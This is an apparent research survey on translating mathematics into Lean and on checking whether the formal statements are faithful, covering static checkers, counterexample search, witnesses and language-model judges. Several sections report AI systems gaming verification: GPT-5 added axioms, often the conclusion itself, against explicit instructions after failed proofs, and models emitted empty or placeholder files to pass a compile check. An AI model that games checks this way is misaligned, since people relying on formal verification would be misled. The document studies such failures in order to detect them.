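Suppose the premises are that the cat is blue and that anything blue is nice, and a model must prove in Lean that the cat is nice. The model could skip the reasoning by adding `axiom h : Nice Cat` and giving `h` as the proof. Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on would include `h`, but a legitimate proof would also depend on axioms, because the premises are stated as axioms. Somebody would have to compare the list with the English text to see that `h` is not one of the premises.

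Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful one would not. The definition doesn't require intent, so it includes accidental errors that make such a proof possible.

In the main experiment, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In one condition, it chose its own answer. In another, the prompt told it which answer to prove, and each puzzle ran once for "true" and once for "false". A third condition added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough. Each condition ran three times, and the model could revise its file after seeing Lean's error messages.

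The researchers flagged an output if it proved the wrong answer or if the model proved both "true" and "false" for the same puzzle. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the flagged translations.

They found no evidence of systematic gaming here. When the models chose freely, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. When told what to prove, the models reported failure in 40–76% of cases, depending on the condition. Reporting failure was often right, since at most one of the two directions should normally be provable.

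Of 124 wrong answers that the judge classified, 95 came with a faithful translation. Some puzzles had contradictory premises. In one, a premise states that James works in the lab, and the next states that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job, so even a faithful translation proves both answers. After Kim and colleagues removed such puzzles, GPT-5 with the hint still proved both answers for four FOLIO puzzles, and the other combinations of model and prompt did so for none.

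The other 29 wrong answers involved unfaithful translations: 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it. The most common fault was adding a fact from general knowledge. These additions are weak evidence of exploitation, because a hint that literal translation may fail is likely to lead the model to add such facts.

### Axioms added after a failed proof

GPT-5 behaved differently when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. It first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. They then gave the file back and told it to add the proof and change nothing else. In 107 of 909 runs, about 12%, GPT-5 added an axiom anyway. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs.

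Two of the 107 cases of an added axiom came from faulty puzzles. In 59 of the remaining 105, the added axiom was the conclusion itself, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms, which makes every statement provable. On puzzles where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others, the runs with an added axiom took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest. This difference suggests that GPT-5 added axioms as a fallback after failed proofs, and it is the study's best evidence that the model distorted statements to make them provable.

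The set-up encouraged that fallback, however. The second stage had to return a complete file with a proof, even when the theorem did not follow from the axioms, and it could not send a bad translation back to the first stage. It could still write "Uncertain" below the file. GPT-5 did so in one case after adding the conclusion as an axiom, which suggests it was not trying to pass off a false proof as real.

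GPT-5's wrong definite answers on FOLIO rose from 21 in the free-choice condition to 111 in the two-stage condition. But DeepSeek-R1's rose from 20 to 72 with hardly any added axioms, so mistakes in the first stage, as well as added axioms, must have caused many of the errors.

Some unfaithful outputs went undetected. One puzzle's premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the country won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The answer was correct and the axioms never changed, so nothing flagged the output. This is a mild example, though, because most people would read the English sentence the same way.

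In a worse case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "designed by" as "adores" in a puzzle about "a design by Max". It concluded "uncertain" in its reasoning but then answered "true", when the correct answer was "false". The wrong answer triggered a flag, but the judge passed the translation as faithful. When the researchers checked 50 flagged cases by hand, they found six where the judge had missed an error. Nobody knows how common such errors are among outputs that were never flagged.

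The study supports the claim that GPT-5 sometimes violated explicit instructions by changing what it had to prove after failing to prove it, but it doesn't establish deliberate exploitation. Both models date from 2025, and the study tested them on short logic puzzles, which are very different from research mathematics.

### Five ways to pass with an incomplete theorem

Misstatements also arise when nobody asks for a proof. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a program named AViD Journal, which translates the theorems of a paper into Lean and searches for earlier versions of them, to judge whether the paper's results are new. Its experiments on real papers needed only the statements, so a file could pass with `sorry` in place of each proof. Five kinds of faulty file got through during development, each after Porto had acted to stop the one before:

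1. **Empty files.** In the first run, all five outputs were files with no content, which Lean accepts without complaint. Porto began to require at least one definition or theorem.
2. **A definition that was simply `True`.** One file contained `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational, but this definition mentions neither a number nor a triangle. Porto strengthened the prompt to forbid such placeholders.
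3. **A definition without its theorem.** For the same paper, the model then defined congruent numbers correctly and left out the theorem about them.
4. **`sorry` inside a definition.** The name and type of the central object were present, but its content was missing.
5. **Half of a theorem.** The paper's theorem was an equivalence, and the Lean version stated only one direction. Everything it did state was correct.

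Porto concludes that no automatic test can replace a human reader. This is true of the last case, but software could catch most of the others. For instance, a program can check that a file contains a theorem. Lean can also list the axioms behind a definition separately from those behind the theorem that uses it, which would reveal the hidden `sorry`.

These failures fit the incentive to compile, since an empty file is the easiest file to produce that compiles. They don't establish an error rate or explain why the model produced an empty file, and it may just have stopped attempting the translation. Porto later checked seven translations by hand and found four faithful, but those four came from papers also used to choose the translation model. One of the unfaithful translations defined a random event as the set of all possible outcomes, so the event always happens.

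### What feedback from Lean adds

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) compared how often AI formalizations compile with how often they are faithful, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. Their main system was GPT-5.2 with three tools: Lean's error messages, a search of Mathlib and the web, and first drafts from Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They accepted an output if it compiled and two language models both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

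The system produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 were accepted (57.7%). Human reviewers examined the other 67 and judged 54 of them unfaithful. At least 27% of the statements that compiled were therefore unfaithful.

The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 with different sets of tools:

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
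| Error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Error messages, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Error messages are worth having because they nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but they also multiplied the number of rejected ones by eight. With error messages, a run stops as soon as the file compiles in Lean. The prompt also asks the model to check the meaning, but nothing enforces this, so a repair that removes an error by changing the theorem also ends the run.

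Many of the resulting mistakes look honest. One textbook exercise says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lightly rewritten, the system's version was:

```
theorem one_mem_of_closed {n : ℕ}
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ)) (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
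  sorry
```

Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all three hypotheses, but for n ≥ 1 it does not contain the identity. This makes the formal statement false, so the error would only have hindered a prover.

In another exercise, an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when it is never 0 and maps every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean version of the second condition requires only that *some* loop through each value of g can shrink this way. A constant loop always can, so every function that is never 0 meets the condition. The Lean statement is therefore also false, because g(z) = z on the plane without 0 is never 0 but has no logarithm there.

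Specialized models did worse than GPT-5.2. The study had two newer language models review the rejected outputs. By that review, at least 60% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's statements that compiled were wrong, as were at least 47% of Herald's. Many of the errors were crude, such as statements that are true by definition and hypotheses that contradict each other.

Newer general-purpose models do better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's statements compiled, as did 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements and rejected 54 outputs in all. A review of the 54 found real translation errors in only 4 and traced most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge.

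One of the four errors is subtle. Claude Opus 5.5 had to express the number of abelian groups of order n in Lean, and it described the groups as different multiplications on `Fin n`, Lean's type of the numbers below n. When the statement compared two of these groups, Lean used the standard multiplication on `Fin n` for both, so all the groups counted as the same. The statement therefore implies that there is only one abelian group of order 4, when there are two.

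The true error rate of these models could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 378 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the 27% figure comes from an older model in a loop that rewards compiling, and the best current models seem to make far fewer mistakes on textbook statements.

### Translating a statement that is false

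Some of the textbook statements were wrong, and the two newer models handled several of them differently. One exercise about the compactness of a product X × Y is false when one of the spaces is empty and the other is not compact. GPT-6 Astra translated the statement literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 added the condition that the spaces are nonempty. Another exercise requires the wrong one of two spaces to be Hausdorff, and both models copied the error.

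Whether the translator should correct a mistake depends on what the translation is for. A mathematician building a library wants the repaired theorem, preferably with a note about the change. Someone using Lean to check a student's solution, or another model's reasoning, needs the translation to keep the mistake, because otherwise Lean will approve an argument that was wrong.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, built a test for this second use. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human annotators had marked as correct, and had a language model make a small change to each step so that it became false. An autoformalizer then translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. They distinguish three failures:

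- *Error induction*: a valid step becomes a false formal statement.
- *Silent correction*: an invalid step becomes a true formal statement.
- *Semantic drift*: the translation has the right truth value but a different meaning.

The test can detect the first two, because Lean can confirm that a formal statement is true or false. The test cannot detect semantic drift, because a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

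In one example, a step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaces the number 45 with 51. The model Kimina translated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translation of the altered step was vacuously true, and the prover proved it.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized autoformalizers and four general-purpose models. All four specialized ones often turned false steps into true statements, but their translations of valid steps were refuted much less often. Random mistakes would not obviously favor true statements. The researchers suggest that the pattern arises because developers train these systems to produce correct, provable Lean. That is plausible, though the experiment didn't vary the training.

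Among the specialized models, Goedel preserved valid steps best, and on the three harder sets of problems it also made the most silent corrections. These two results are linked partly because of how the silent-correction rate is calculated. The rate is a share of all altered steps, including those where the translator produced no usable Lean or the prover reached no verdict. A weak translator has many such steps, which leaves fewer that can count as silent corrections.

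A model can formalize proofs well without silently correcting false steps. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to produce usable Lean and were good at preserving valid steps, yet they corrected far fewer false steps than Goedel did.

The benchmark's summary score can hide silent corrections. It adds half the error-induction rate, half the silent-correction rate and the share of steps with no usable translation. Goedel has the best score of the four specialized models, despite its silent corrections, because it rarely fails in the other two ways. The silent-correction rate matters more than the summary score for checking someone's reasoning.

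Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found the same tendency in models that translate whole proofs. When they changed a number or a symbol in a written proof, the seven models they tested often restored the original.

### How errors spread

How far a misstatement spreads depends on what kind of library entry it becomes. A theorem that is too weak does limited damage if it has a proof, because Lean will reject any later attempt to use it as the full result.

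A faulty definition can compile without warning. If a library defines "n is a congruent number" as `True`, later theorems about congruent numbers will compile but prove nothing about them.

A false statement without a proof is even more dangerous. Suppose somebody stores the faulty theorem about matrices, with `sorry` in place of its proof, for others to build on. A later prover could apply it to the set that contains only the 1 × 1 zero matrix, conclude that the identity is in that set, and derive 1 = 0. Lean would still list the `sorry` among the axioms used, but people working on a project that accepts unproved statements expect to see it there.

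In Porto's program, an error in one formal statement can carry over into later ones. All the papers it processes share one Lean project, and it adds each finished statement to an index that it searches before Mathlib. It can also enter a result as an axiom, with a reference to the source. Porto does not measure how often a faulty entry affected a later one.

Autoformalizers can also learn errors from their training data. Cornish and colleagues released 102,272 translations by the four specialized models, partly for training new autoformalizers, and warn that the translations contain those models' errors. Labels record whether each source step had been altered and whether the prover proved the translation, so a developer can remove the known silent corrections, but no label marks semantic drift. Keeping only the translations that a prover can prove would remove the false ones but leave the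 vacuous and weakened ones, which the next model would learn from as if they were correct.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring how errors pass from one model to another. Giving GPT-5.2 access to Herald's drafts raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 4.0 percentage points across the other combinations of tools. The share accepted as faithful rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

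## Automatic tests of a formal statement

AI systems can write formal statements faster than people can read them, so developers have built tests that need no human reader. The simplest tests use only the formal statement, not the text it came from. They can detect a statement that is false or vacuous, or one that may depend on a junk value, but a true statement that covers less than its author intended often passes.

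### Guards that a program can prove

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 static checkers, which are programs that analyse Lean statements without needing a proof. The ones for junk values work in three steps:

1. Find a risky operation, such as a/b or a subtraction of natural numbers.
2. Write down the guard that would make it safe, which is b ≠ 0 for a/b and b ≤ a for a − b.
3. Try to prove the guard from the statement's hypotheses, and issue a warning only if this fails.

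Searching the hypotheses for the text "b ≠ 0" would be simpler, but a guard often follows from something else. Take this theorem:

```
theorem quotient_bound (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) :
    (n - 1) / (n - 2) ≤ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement needs three guards: 1 ≤ n, 2 ≤ n and n − 2 ≠ 0. It contains none of them, but Lean's `omega`, a procedure for linear arithmetic, derives all three from 2 < n, so the checkers for subtraction and division give no warning. If the hypothesis were 2 ≤ n, the third guard would fail at n = 2 and produce a warning. The theorem would still be true at n = 2, but only because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

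False alarms occur when a guard exists in a form that the checker misses:

```
theorem two_div_pos (x : {r : ℝ // 0 < r}) : 0 < 2 / x.val := by
  sorry
```

Here x is a real number packaged with a proof that it is positive, and `x.val` is the number itself, so the division is safe. But the positivity is part of x's type and is not listed as a separate hypothesis, so the checker fails to prove `x.val ≠ 0` and issues a warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that their automation proves about 60% of valid guards.

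To reduce the false alarms, they gave each warning and the surrounding code to a language model. On ProverBench, GPT-5.2 cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277:

| Kind of warning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 187 | 142 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 89 | 52 |
| Root, logarithm or inverse | 151 | 83 |
| Total | 427 | 277 |

They report that the filter kept every warning they knew to be real. That is hard to reconcile with their test on 55 hand-labelled warnings from the same benchmark, where GPT-5.2 removed 10 of the 13 false alarms but also 7 of the 42 real warnings. If that sample is typical, about 60 of the 150 discarded warnings were real. The starting figure is also puzzling, because their audit of all the benchmarks lists only 107 warnings of these three kinds for ProverBench. The filter may help a reviewer decide what to read first, but some of the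 warnings it discards may be real.

The checkers also cover only the functions on their list, which does not include derivatives, infinite sums or dimensions. Each added function needs its own guard. For Mathlib's infinite sums, the guard is absolute convergence, which is much harder to prove automatically than b ≠ 0.

### Counterexample search, from Isabelle to Lean

A missing guard may be harmless, but a counterexample proves a statement false. Isabelle has had tools for finding counterexamples for decades. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, describes a user typing the claim that reversing two joined lists is the same as reversing each list and joining the results in the original order. Isabelle immediately displays a counterexample with two one-element lists. Joining [a] and [b] and then reversing gives [b, a], while reversing each and then joining gives [a, b].

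Quickcheck tests each lemma when a user states it. Early versions tried only random values, which works badly for a lemma with restrictive hypotheses, because most random values violate them. Later versions also try all small values in turn, or build values designed to satisfy the hypotheses.

Nitpick, Isabelle's other main tool, searches for a small finite structure in which a claim fails. It does this by translating the claim into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Nitpick can also search for a structure in which a set of conditions holds. In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) told other Lean users that someone who has just defined a graph can ask for an example with a given number of vertices.

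Bayer asked whether Lean had anything similar. Henrik Böving replied that the only dedicated tool was SlimCheck, a relative of Quickcheck, and that he knew of nothing like Nitpick. *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory* (2016) had discussed adapting Nitpick's successor, Nunchaku, to the kind of logic Lean uses, and Le Hénaff's *Research Internship Report* (2018) had described a connection between Nunchaku and Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a newer attempt, Chako, but say that Lean's richer types still make such translations difficult.

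SlimCheck is now a separate package named Plausible. The *Plausible* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, shows it refuting the claim that any two arrays of the same size are equal, with the arrays [0] and [1]. Plausible still has difficulty with hypotheses. Ma (2025), in *How to use `plausible`*, tried it on the claim that if x and y have no common factor, neither do x² and y. The claim is true, but Plausible reported that it had given up for lack of values satisfying the hypothesis, so a user would learn nothing about the claim from the test.

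A bigger limitation is that the tool has to evaluate the claim for each set of values. In Bayer's thread, Eric Wieser called SlimCheck not "fit for purpose" because it handled only *decidable* conditions, those for which Lean has a procedure that returns true or false. No program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, so random testing cannot handle most of analysis. Kevin Buzzard hoped the tool would one day refute claims about topological spaces by trying random three-point spaces.

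The method works well where the objects are finite. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a tool for proving in Lean that two database queries always return the same result. If they do not, an adapted version of Plausible looks for a small database on which they differ. A language model can also suggest a database, which Lean then checks. Every counterexample comes with a proof that the queries differ, so the tool rejects wrong suggestions.

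Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tests benchmark statements in the same way, on values such as integers from −10 to 10 and small lists. This can expose a truncated subtraction or a forgotten zero case. The miniF2F problem about a cube root has the counterexample r = −(3 + √5)³, which the checker cannot find.

### Asking a prover for the negation

A prover can look for subtler counterexamples by trying to prove that the statement is false. The instructions for the prover h1, in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*, recommend negating the entire theorem, with every variable and hypothesis inside the negation. For a theorem of the form "for all x, H(x) implies C(x)", negating only the conclusion gives a different claim:

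| What the prover proves | Meaning | "Every prime is odd" | A vacuous theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation of the entire theorem | Some x satisfies H but not C | True, because of 2 | False |
| Theorem with its conclusion negated | Every x that satisfies H fails C | False, because of 3 | True |

Only the first claim refutes the theorem. The second helps detect vacuity, because if a prover can derive both C and its negation from the same hypotheses, those hypotheses contradict each other. In the faulty *CombiBench* problem about repeating words, for instance, one can prove both that there are at least n ubiquitous words and that there are fewer.

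The h1 instructions also warn against concluding that a theorem is false because it seems too hard to prove. The prover may switch to a disproof only when it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses one language model to propose a counterexample and another to prove in Lean that it works. On a validation set of counterexample problems, the trained system beat existing provers by 14 to 24 percentage points. Most of the gain came from training the second model, so proving a counterexample in Lean appears to have been a bigger obstacle than finding one.

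*Formal Conjectures* runs AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. This catches some mistakes, but a failed search for a disproof is weak evidence that a statement is sound. AlphaProof ran ten times on a fixed set of 100 statements and disproved none of them, but the maintainers' later audit found four that cannot be proved as written.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, has a similar test for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Automated provers tried its formal statements with the right answer and with a wrong one, and neither proved nor refuted any of the 200 statements in its benchmark. Some of these problems are already solved, so their formal statements, if faithful, should be provable with the right answer. The provers evidently could not find difficult proofs, so their failure rules out only easy shortcuts. The project also obtained full Lean proofs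 of the formal statements of 50 solved problems, which are better evidence.

### Two obligations for each theorem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker detects vacuous theorems by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses with simple automation. If it finds none, the hypotheses may still be contradictory. A *non-vacuity witness*, a proved example in which all the hypotheses hold, shows that they are not contradictory.

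Clason and colleagues required witnesses throughout AutoIP, their Lean library on inverse problems. For each theorem, a program generated two obligations, one to find an instance in which the hypotheses hold and one to find an instance in which they fail. For the theorem that every natural number above 1 has a prime factor, the obligations and their proofs would be:

```
example : ∃ n : ℕ, 1 < n := ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
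example : ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ 1 < n := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The first obligation rules out a vacuous theorem. The second catches hypotheses that always hold, such as 0 ≤ n for a natural number n. Such hypotheses make a theorem appear to depend on a condition when it does not.

AI agents proved all 503 of the library's obligations. The test files have 13,250 lines, compared with 22,312 in the library itself, and would be a heavy burden for people to write. Because an ordinary program generated the obligations, the agents could not make the tests easier. They could still choose uninformative examples, and in one case this hid a serious problem.

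### A theorem that only zero could satisfy

The problem was in the convergence theorem from the first section, which the agents' proofs never used. It belongs to the theory of inverse problems, where an operator T turns an unknown x into data Tx, as a camera turns a scene into a blurred image. The measured data yᵟ may differ from the exact data y by up to δ. A regularization method is a family of maps R_α that reconstruct x from the data, together with a rule for choosing the parameter α.

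T†y denotes the ideal reconstruction from exact data y, and E(y, δ) denotes the largest possible distance between R_α yᵟ and T†y when the noise is at most δ. The method *converges* if, for every y that has an ideal reconstruction, E(y, δ) tends to 0 as δ does.

The theorem derives convergence from a bound on the error for well-behaved unknowns. These have the form x = (T\*T)^(ν/2) w, where T\* is the adjoint of T, w has size at most ρ, and ν measures how smooth x is. The method is *order optimal* if, for some constant c,

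E(Tx, δ) ≤ c · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1))

for all such x and all δ > 0. According to the theorem, a method converges if it is order optimal for one fixed ν and every ρ > 0, with the same rule for choosing α each time. (The full version requires this for a family of rescaled rules, which does not affect the argument below.)

The theorem is true, and AI agents proved it in Lean. They then proved that its hypothesis can hold by taking T to be the zero operator on a space containing only 0. Lean accepted this proof, and nobody noticed a problem. Clason and colleagues later required every such example to be nontrivial. The agents kept the zero operator only in this case, and an AI review explained why.

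The constant c does not depend on ρ, so one can let ρ tend to 0:

1. Take x = 0. It has the required form for every ρ, with w = 0, and its exact data are 0.
2. Let the measured data yᵟ be pure noise, of size at most δ. The ideal reconstruction is 0, so the error is the size of R_α yᵟ. This is at most c · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1)) for *every* ρ > 0.
3. The reconstruction does not depend on ρ, but the bound tends to 0 as ρ does. So R_α yᵟ = 0.

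For example, with ν = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1c at ρ = 1 and 0.001c at ρ = 0.0001, and the same reconstruction must satisfy both.

The hypothesis therefore forces the method to return 0 for all data of size at most δ. If the maps R_α are linear and α depends only on δ, the method returns 0 for all data, because any data can be scaled down to size δ. It can then converge only if T = 0. Tikhonov regularization, the best-known method, uses R_α = (T\*T + αI)⁻¹T\*. This returns 0 only if T\*y = 0, so it cannot satisfy the hypothesis unless T = 0, no matter how a finite α is chosen.

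One way to avoid the problem is to let α be infinite, in which case the method returns 0. A standard 1996 textbook by Engl, Hanke and Neubauer does this for one rule, the discrepancy principle, and applies the theorem correctly there. But the book says that all the rules it considers satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which is false for rules that depend only on δ. Clason's lecture notes do not allow an infinite α, and they apply the theorem in two places where its hypothesis fails. Other arguments show that the convergence results in the notes are still true.

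The Lean statement was faithful to the textbook, so comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in how the literature used the theorem, and it emerged only because somebody demanded a better example than zero. Clason and colleagues removed the theorem from their library.

### Known cases for new definitions

Witnesses for a theorem do not show that its definitions are right. Authors can test a definition separately by proving *test lemmas*, small facts that should hold if the definition is correct. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 test lemmas and includes proofs of 2,103. The other 41 are less useful, because a test lemma reveals a fault only when somebody tries to prove it.

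The collection's faulty definition of polynomial growth shows how a test lemma works. The group of integers should satisfy the definition, because n or fewer steps of +1 or −1 from 0 can reach only 2n + 1 integers. Only finite groups satisfy the faulty version, so an author who tried to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would get stuck and find the mistake.

The choice of test case matters. A test lemma about the free group on two generators would not have revealed the error. That group grows exponentially, so it should fail the definition, and it also fails the faulty version.

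Test lemmas played a large part in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished verifying a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean in July 2022. The theorem says that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero. If somebody had accidentally defined Extⁱ to be always zero, the theorem would have been trivial. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) recounts that Johan Commelin, one of the project's leaders, raised this kind of risk in a talk. The project therefore published a test suite to let readers check whether the objects in the theorem behave as they should. For Extⁱ, the obvious test would be a known case where it is not zero.

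When a theorem depends on thousands of definitions, even a good test suite leaves readers to infer what the theorem is about from a limited number of cases. It is stronger to prove properties that determine an object completely. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) recommend writing a specification of how each important object behaves, independent of its construction. If only one object can meet the specification, any definition that meets it is correct.

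For example, in finite dimensions, B is the Moore–Penrose inverse of T exactly when TBT = T, BTB = B, and both TB and BT equal their own adjoints. Tau Ceti, another Lean library, has a definition of the inverse that covers fewer operators, and Clason and colleagues used these equations to compare it with their own. Their inverse satisfies the equations whenever the range of T is closed, and only one operator can satisfy them, so the two definitions agree wherever both apply.

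### Why the dimension lemma passes

The first, weakened version of the dimension lemma from AutoIP passes all these tests. Its hypothesis was `finrank U < finrank V`, where `finrank` is 0 for an infinite-dimensional space. The lemma is true, so it has no counterexample. A line U and a plane V in three-dimensional space satisfy the hypothesis, and swapping them violates it, so the lemma meets both non-vacuity obligations without any trivial spaces. Test lemmas would not help either, because `finrank` behaves as Mathlib documents.

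A static checker that covered `finrank` might also miss the fault. The guard would be that V is finite-dimensional, which follows from the hypothesis. If `finrank V` is larger than another natural number, it is not 0, so V must be finite-dimensional. To catch the fault, the checker would have to prove the guard without using the hypothesis that contains `finrank`.

The second non-vacuity obligation could even hide the fault. If U is a line and V is infinite-dimensional, the informal hypothesis holds but the formal one is false, so this pair would count as a valid example of the hypothesis failing. A tester has to know what the informal lemma was supposed to cover to recognize that failure as a mistake.

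## Comparing a formal statement with its source

A program can find the fault in the weakened dimension lemma only by comparing the formal statement with the informal one. It can ask a language model whether the two match, or translate the formal statement back into English and compare the two English versions. It can also try to prove the formal statement equivalent to one that somebody already trusts.

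### Language models as judges

The simplest method is to show a language model the formal statement and its source and ask for a grade. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for checking written proofs, has a model score five aspects of each translation, such as whether quantifiers keep their order and hypotheses remain hypotheses. A translation passes only if its total score and its scores on the most important aspects are high enough.

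Zhang and colleagues accept a translation only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. To test this rule, they had three blinded reviewers grade 59 translations by the prover Aristotle. The reviewers' majority verdict matched the rule's on 54. They confirmed 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances, but only 4 of its 7 rejections of statements that compiled. The second judge added little protection, since Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems in the study.

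People also disagree about what a statement must make explicit. One exercise is to prove that the map x ↦ (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both models gave it 10, one reviewer accepted it, and the other two rejected it.

A grade comes with no proof that it is right. For example, a model that takes `finrank` to mean "dimension", as most mathematicians would, will miss the problem with the dimension lemma.

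### What a reviewer gets from 320 flags

Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models the narrower question of whether a Lean statement has a particular type of fault. They defined six types and used 92 benchmark problems with known labels. For each problem and type, they gave the model the English text, the Lean statement, a definition of the fault and three examples, and asked for a yes or no answer. Each model made 552 judgments.

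With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 0.24, a recall of 0.91 and an accuracy of 54.6%. Precision is the share of flags that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the model flags. Together the three figures determine roughly how the 552 judgments divide:

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 243 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 224 | 232 |
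| Total | 85 | 467 | 552 |

A reviewer would have to read about 320 flags to find 77 faults. The flags average 3.5 per problem, so they hardly narrow down which problems to read. A flagged pair of problem and fault type is a real fault 24% of the time, against 15% for a random pair. The model's "no" answers are more informative, since only about 3% of unflagged pairs are faults. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate.

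The set also contains far more faults than a typical benchmark, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues built it from problems where people had already reported errors. The model flagged 52% of the pairs that had no fault. If only 20 pairs in 1,000 were faulty, it would correctly flag about 18 pairs and wrongly flag about 510.

The results by fault type use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect judge:

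| Fault type | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition mismatch | Wrong library concept | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Specification error | Missing condition | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifier or indexing mismatch | Counting from 0 instead of 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Domain mismatch | Natural numbers instead of integers | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Problem statement error | The English text is wrong | 0.29 | 0.10 |
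| Formalization error | Contradictory hypotheses | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain the low score for formalization errors by the deeper understanding that such errors require. Overlapping categories may be another reason. A model loses credit if it notices a real fault but files it under the wrong type, and the instructions do not always make the right type clear. One of their examples asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5:

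```
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5 := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the smallest such n is 9. The instructions label this a definition mismatch but also list truncating division as a domain mismatch. Which label the model produced would not matter to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the statement is wrong.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at deciding whether a statement has a fault at all.

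### One fault found, another missed

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, could link each phrase of an informal statement to the matching piece of Lean, mark anything that had no counterpart, and label each link faithful or unfaithful. Four experts annotated 460 statements in the same way, producing 4,982 links, of which 750 were unfaithful. Their annotations also covered the definitions and conventions that each statement depends on, which is what "theory-scale" means.

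Another exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook shows why that context matters. It is about a vector space V and does not mention the scalars, but Axler explains earlier in the book that they may be real or complex. ProofNet's Lean version allows only complex scalars. It therefore omits the real case, and a judge who sees only the exercise cannot tell that Axler meant to include it.

GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. It was much worse at locating the faults, with an F1 score of 47.8% for unfaithful links. It found every fault in 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. Some of this reflects strict scoring, since a link that covers too much text earns only partial credit, but most of the missed faults were in places the model had not linked at all. Repairing only the fault that such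 a judge reports will often leave the statement wrong.

The researchers also removed the informal context from 146 statements. In 85 of these, the Lean version was faithful under one reading of the remaining text and unfaithful under another. The right answer in these cases was "undecidable", which GPT-6 Astra gave 28.2% of the time. When the researchers supplied the context for each reading, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time, so it could handle the mathematics. Without the context, it usually made its own assumption.

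The benchmark measures how good the judges are. It does not certify any particular translation.

### Judges inside a repair loop

Many translation systems use a judge's complaints to revise the statement, so a wrong complaint can do harm. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, studied such a loop with eight checks. Four of them read the proof assistant's output. In the other four, a language model judges whether:

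- each symbol refers to the right concept;
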